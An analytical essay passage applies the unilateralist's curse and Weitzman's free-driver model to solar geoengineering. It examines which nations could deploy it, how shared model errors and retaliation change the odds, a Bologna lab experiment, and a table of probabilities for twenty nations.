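Estimates of how many actors could carry out solar geoengineering vary widely. Weitzman put the cost at around eight billion dollars a year and thought any determined country with even a medium-sized economy could pay for it. Armstrong thought most cities could. Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, say many states and even some non-state actors could afford it.

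Horton and colleagues estimate that the programme would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, but they think money is not the main obstacle. The aerosols have to reach the lower stratosphere over the tropics or subtropics, where that layer is highest, and no existing aircraft can carry heavy loads there. The programme would need between just under a hundred and several hundred specially designed planes. Only ten countries seem able to develop them: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, Britain, France and Germany. The planes would also need bases in both hemispheres, which six of the ten already have.

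Horton and colleagues then conclude that, of the ten, only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition. For example, if India tried while both objected, China could stop exporting the ingredients that India's drug industry depends on.

For an initiative worth −1, going from twenty naive nations to two lowers the chance of action from 97% to 29%.

One of the Cold War cases that Horton and colleagues cite supports their view less than they suggest. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. Horton and colleagues count this as a success for the superpowers because both countries eventually stopped. But a cooling programme that lasted eleven or seventeen years against the superpowers' wishes could do a great deal of harm. However, outsiders could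 probably obstruct a large fleet flying from tropical bases more easily than an occasional bomb test, so the right number may still be closer to two than to ten.

Another case shows that one superpower can act over the other's objections. In 1963 the United States put a belt of tiny copper needles into orbit to test a communications system, although astronomers had protested and the Soviet Union had threatened to destroy the experiment.

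Private ventures operate on a far smaller scale. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that Make Sunsets, a startup known for its controversial "cooling credits", has 13 months of cash left. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports on a better-funded company, but $75 million is less than 1% of Horton and colleagues' estimate of the cost of one year of a large programme. Stardust wants governments as customers, so it may affect the number of actors mainly by making the technology available to more states.

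More countries might be able to run a smaller programme, such as one that cooled only the poles, because it could use modified versions of existing planes. But SRM360, an information site about reflecting sunlight, says preparations would take at least a decade and the programme would cost billions of dollars a year. In Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024), Wake Smith estimates that the airports alone would cost about $15 billion and says only the largest economies could afford the programme.

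At the other extreme, *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (Reynolds and Wagner, 2019) explores whether non-state actors could cool the planet with many small balloons. The number of actors could then be huge, but the model would not fit, because each balloon would add a little cooling and no single owner would decide the outcome.

### Who would act

Armstrong used geoengineering to argue that counting everyone able to act exaggerates the danger. If every city that could afford a programme decided independently, some city would almost certainly start one. But he thought it very unlikely that a single city would do so over the rest of the world's objections. He expected long, tedious negotiations, like those over pollution, until every powerful actor accepted the result, at least grudgingly. Negotiators would also have to share their information and their estimates of the benefits,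 which would directly reduce the curse.

His argument depends on countries negotiating. Martin and Moore find almost no global governance specific to this technology, and they think existing international law would only weakly constrain a state acting alone. A government under enough pressure at home might not wait for talks to finish.

Keys and Bell (2024) tried to identify such governments. They looked for states with the capacity to start a programme, a strong motive to change their local climate, confidence that they could sustain the programme, and little sensitivity to global condemnation. The states that meet most or all of these conditions are concentrated around the Arabian Sea. Horton and colleagues would expect the superpowers to stop most of these states. The disagreement is partly about what counts as acting, since a state might be able to begin a programme that it could not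 keep going for decades.

A nation's own choices also affect whether it counts as an actor. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some nations may be unable to act only because they judged the initiative harmful and never developed the means. If ten countries could build the planes and only the two most enthusiastic do, an analyst who counts fleets will find two actors. Because these two are the most enthusiastic of ten, the chance that at least one goes ahead is much closer to the figure for ten nations than for two.

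### Noise and shared models

Nobody has measured σ, because doing so requires knowing the true value. The best available clue is how much informed people disagree. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding of research on the subject. People who disagree this much probably have estimates on both sides of zero. Such a split would be common if the noise were about as large as the harm, but rare if the harm were three times as large as the noise.

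The spread of opinion doesn't reveal errors that everyone shares, and governments would get much of their evidence from the same climate models. *Response of the Indian summer monsoon to global warming* (2021) describes GeoMIP, a project in which climate modelling groups all run the same idealised simulations. Comparing the results helps to expose errors in individual models, but not a wrong assumption built into all of them, which every government that relied on the models would inherit. Real eruptions are a limited check, because Pinatubo's cooling ended too soon to show what decades of injections would do.

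The models also share gaps. Diao, Keys and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have rarely simulated unilateral deployment. This is the most important case for the curse, but governments know less about it than about other cases, and they all lack the same evidence.

One way to choose a value for the error correlation, ρ, is to separate a nation's prediction of the physical effects from its judgment of how good or bad they would be. If all nations base their predictions on the same models, judge the effects independently, and are equally uncertain about both, ρ is 0.5, though this is only a convenient middle value. With σ = 1, the nations' estimates would then have a standard deviation of only 0.71 around their average, so anyone who estimated the noise from the visible disagreement would underestimate it.

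### Cost, retaliation and the need to continue

A programme's true value already includes its direct cost, so that cost raises a government's threshold for acting only if the government cares more about its own money than about equally large losses elsewhere.

Retaliation is different because it falls mainly on the nation that acts. Besides cutting off drug ingredients, China could pressure Russia, which supplies and maintains much of India's military equipment. Either superpower could also attack India's digital infrastructure. SRM360's *Unilateral deployment* says that even powerful countries would face constraints that make acting alone less attractive.

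These threats don't raise every nation's bar equally. If twenty nations all have a bar of 1 and independent errors, an initiative worth −1 goes ahead 36.9% of the time. If two of them are superpowers that have nothing to fear and follow the naive rule, while the other eighteen keep a bar of 1, it goes ahead 53.2% of the time. Keys and Bell's last condition, insensitivity to condemnation, describes nations whose bar is low for another reason.

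A cooling programme also has to continue for a long time. *Towards legitimacy of the solar geoengineering research enterprise* (2018) explains that aerosol particles soon leave the atmosphere, so operators must keep replacing them. If a large programme stopped suddenly, the warming it had offset would return quickly. This danger to everyone lowers the programme's true value, but it can also lead a careful government to demand stronger evidence before starting.

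The need to continue also lowers the risk, because a government must approve the aircraft, then the bases and then the first flights, while a scientist who leaks a discovery needs to favour it only once. Requiring two scientists in a laboratory to approve a release lowers the risk in the same way. If each of twenty nations needs two entirely independent reviews in favour, the chance that at least one acts falls from 96.8% to 39.9%.

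Real reviews would repeat many of the same errors, so the benefit would be smaller. It would also shrink over time. Once a programme is offsetting a lot of warming, a later government might continue it even if it thinks starting was a mistake, because stopping could be worse.

### Errors and interests

The model assumes that nations disagree only because some of them are mistaken. With geoengineering, they would disagree even if they all had perfect information. *A Risk-Based Framework for Assessing the Effectiveness of Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* (2014) notes that some regions may benefit more than others, that some might fare worse than under unchecked warming, and that regions may want different amounts of cooling. Nations may also have motives that have little to do with the climate. Lazard argues in *Planetary Power* (2026) that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue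 the technology for strategic advantage.

In Weitzman's model, nations differ only in this way. Each nation's loss is proportional to the gap between the actual amount of cooling and the amount it prefers. Because adding aerosols costs almost nothing and nobody can remove them, the nation that wants the most cooling sets the level for everyone, and nations that want less get too much. Weitzman calls that nation the *free driver*, in contrast to the free rider who leaves others to pay for cutting emissions.

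The highest value is calculated the same way here as in the unilateralist's curse. Suppose twenty nations' preferred amounts of cooling are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5°C and a standard deviation of 0.25°C. The highest of twenty draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the free driver, the nation that wants the most cooling, will cool the planet by about 0.97°C on average. The result would be the same if 0.5°C were best for everybody and the nations' estimates of it had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.25°C.

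The remedy, though, depends on whether the nation that wants 0.97°C is mistaken about what is best for it. If it is, showing it the others' estimates should help, and it will be glad that somebody stopped it. If it isn't, the others' estimates give it no reason to change its mind. Raising its threshold for acting to serve the common good would leave it worse off, so getting it to do so would take a binding rule, a penalty or compensation.

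Weitzman's three-quarters majority rule is meant to weigh interests, not to pool evidence. It stops the cooling at the level where a quarter of people have enough and three quarters want more. When too much cooling is three times as harmful as too little, a small increase beyond that level would do as much harm as good. In the example, if the nations have equal populations, this level is about 0.33°C, well below the average preference. Nations would vote in proportion to their populations, and none would have to pay another. Weitzman concedes that the proposal is almost surely naive, since international votes have very rarely been binding.

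Bostrom and colleagues also consider a case in which five nations are capable of geoengineering and four of them agree to accept the result of a vote. The fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that letting it vote might be unfair, and that excluding it could encourage others to accept such votes.

In practice, observed disagreement mixes errors with interests. If the two are independent, the variance of nations' stated estimates is

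σ²(1 − ρ) + s²,

where s is the standard deviation of what the programme is really worth to each of them. A variance of 1 could come entirely from private errors, entirely from interests, or from any mixture. Counting how many nations are for and against can't separate the two. Modellers can vary both, as Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues, in *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, do in more than 1,800 scenarios that combine scientific uncertainty with differences in physical effects and economic preferences.

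A more direct test would be to share all the evidence and see whether positions converge. If they do, the disagreement was probably due to error. Continued disagreement would be harder to interpret. Bostrom and colleagues note that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing, and a government may keep defending a mistake for its own reasons.

### A laboratory test of the free driver

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues tested Weitzman's prediction with 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students played in teams of two, each representing a country. The instructions didn't mention the climate, so teams just chose how much to "produce", and the total affected everyone.

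Each team had an ideal total of 2, 6 or 10. In every round it started with 150 points, paid 4 for each unit it produced, and lost 10 for each unit by which the group's total differed from its ideal. Writing g for its own production, G for the total and G* for its ideal, it earned

150 − 4|g| − 10|G − G*|.

A team with an ideal of 10 gains by producing until the total reaches 10, because each unit costs it 4 and saves it 10. The other teams lose from every unit beyond a total of 6. After ten rounds in pairs, the teams played 15 rounds in groups of six, with two teams of each type. Such a group's joint earnings are highest when the total is 6.

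The average total was 9.8, close to the free-driver prediction of 10. The teams with the highest ideal produced 86% of the total. Groups earned 82% of the possible maximum. Teams that wanted 10 earned an average of 115 points per round, and teams that wanted 2 earned 70.

Half the groups could also produce negative amounts, which represents warming the planet to counteract someone else's cooling. Their average total was 5.97, almost exactly the best level, yet they earned only 34% of the maximum. The total was rarely close to its average. It was exactly 6 in 4.4% of rounds, zero or less in about 23%, and 15 or more in about 16%. The groups lost 44% of the maximum to these swings and another 22% to effort wasted on opposing one another. Abatayo and colleagues suggest that, to avoid escalation, teams held back from extreme efforts, which made their choices hard for others to predict. The ability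 to undo an action therefore made the groups worse off here, even though it corrected the average.

The experiment supports the free-driver model but doesn't test the unilateralist's curse. Every team knew its own ideal and every other team's, so no team could overestimate the benefits of acting, and sharing information would have changed nothing. The teams also played for their own earnings. Real governments would face the free-driver problem and the unilateralist's curse at once, but they could also use threats, treaties and side payments, which the students didn't have.

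### The calculation for twenty nations

The table shows the chance that at least one nation goes ahead, given a true value of −1, a noise of 1, an error correlation of 0 or 0.5, and a bar of 0 or 1. These values are illustrative. The evidence supports the idea that nations share errors and face consequences for acting alone, but not these specific values.

| Nations able to act | Naive rule, independent errors | Naive rule, ρ = 0.5 | Bar of 1, independent errors | Bar of 1, ρ = 0.5 |
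| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 29.2% | 25.5% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 53.9% | 20.6% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 65.4% | 36.9% | 19.6% |

For twenty nations, shared errors alone lower the chance of action by about a third, and a bar of 1 alone lowers it by more than three fifths. Together they reduce it from near certainty to about one in five. If only two nations could act, nearly all the reduction would come from the bar.

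The results are just as sensitive to the noise. If σ is 2 instead of 1, a bar of 1 only offsets the extra noise, because an actor with that bar needs an error of 2, again one standard deviation, to favour an initiative worth −1. The last two columns then match the first two, and the lowest figure for twenty nations rises from 19.6% to 65.4%.

The table also leaves out differences of interest. Suppose the programme is worth −1 to the average nation, but its value to individual nations varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and each nation considers only its own benefit. With twenty nations, a noise of 1, ρ = 0.5 and a bar of 1, the chance that at least one nation goes ahead is 61% instead of 19.6%. Perfect information would lower it only to 36.9%, because some nation would often stand to gain enough to go ahead. If the nations differed only in their errors, perfect information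 would lower the chance to zero.
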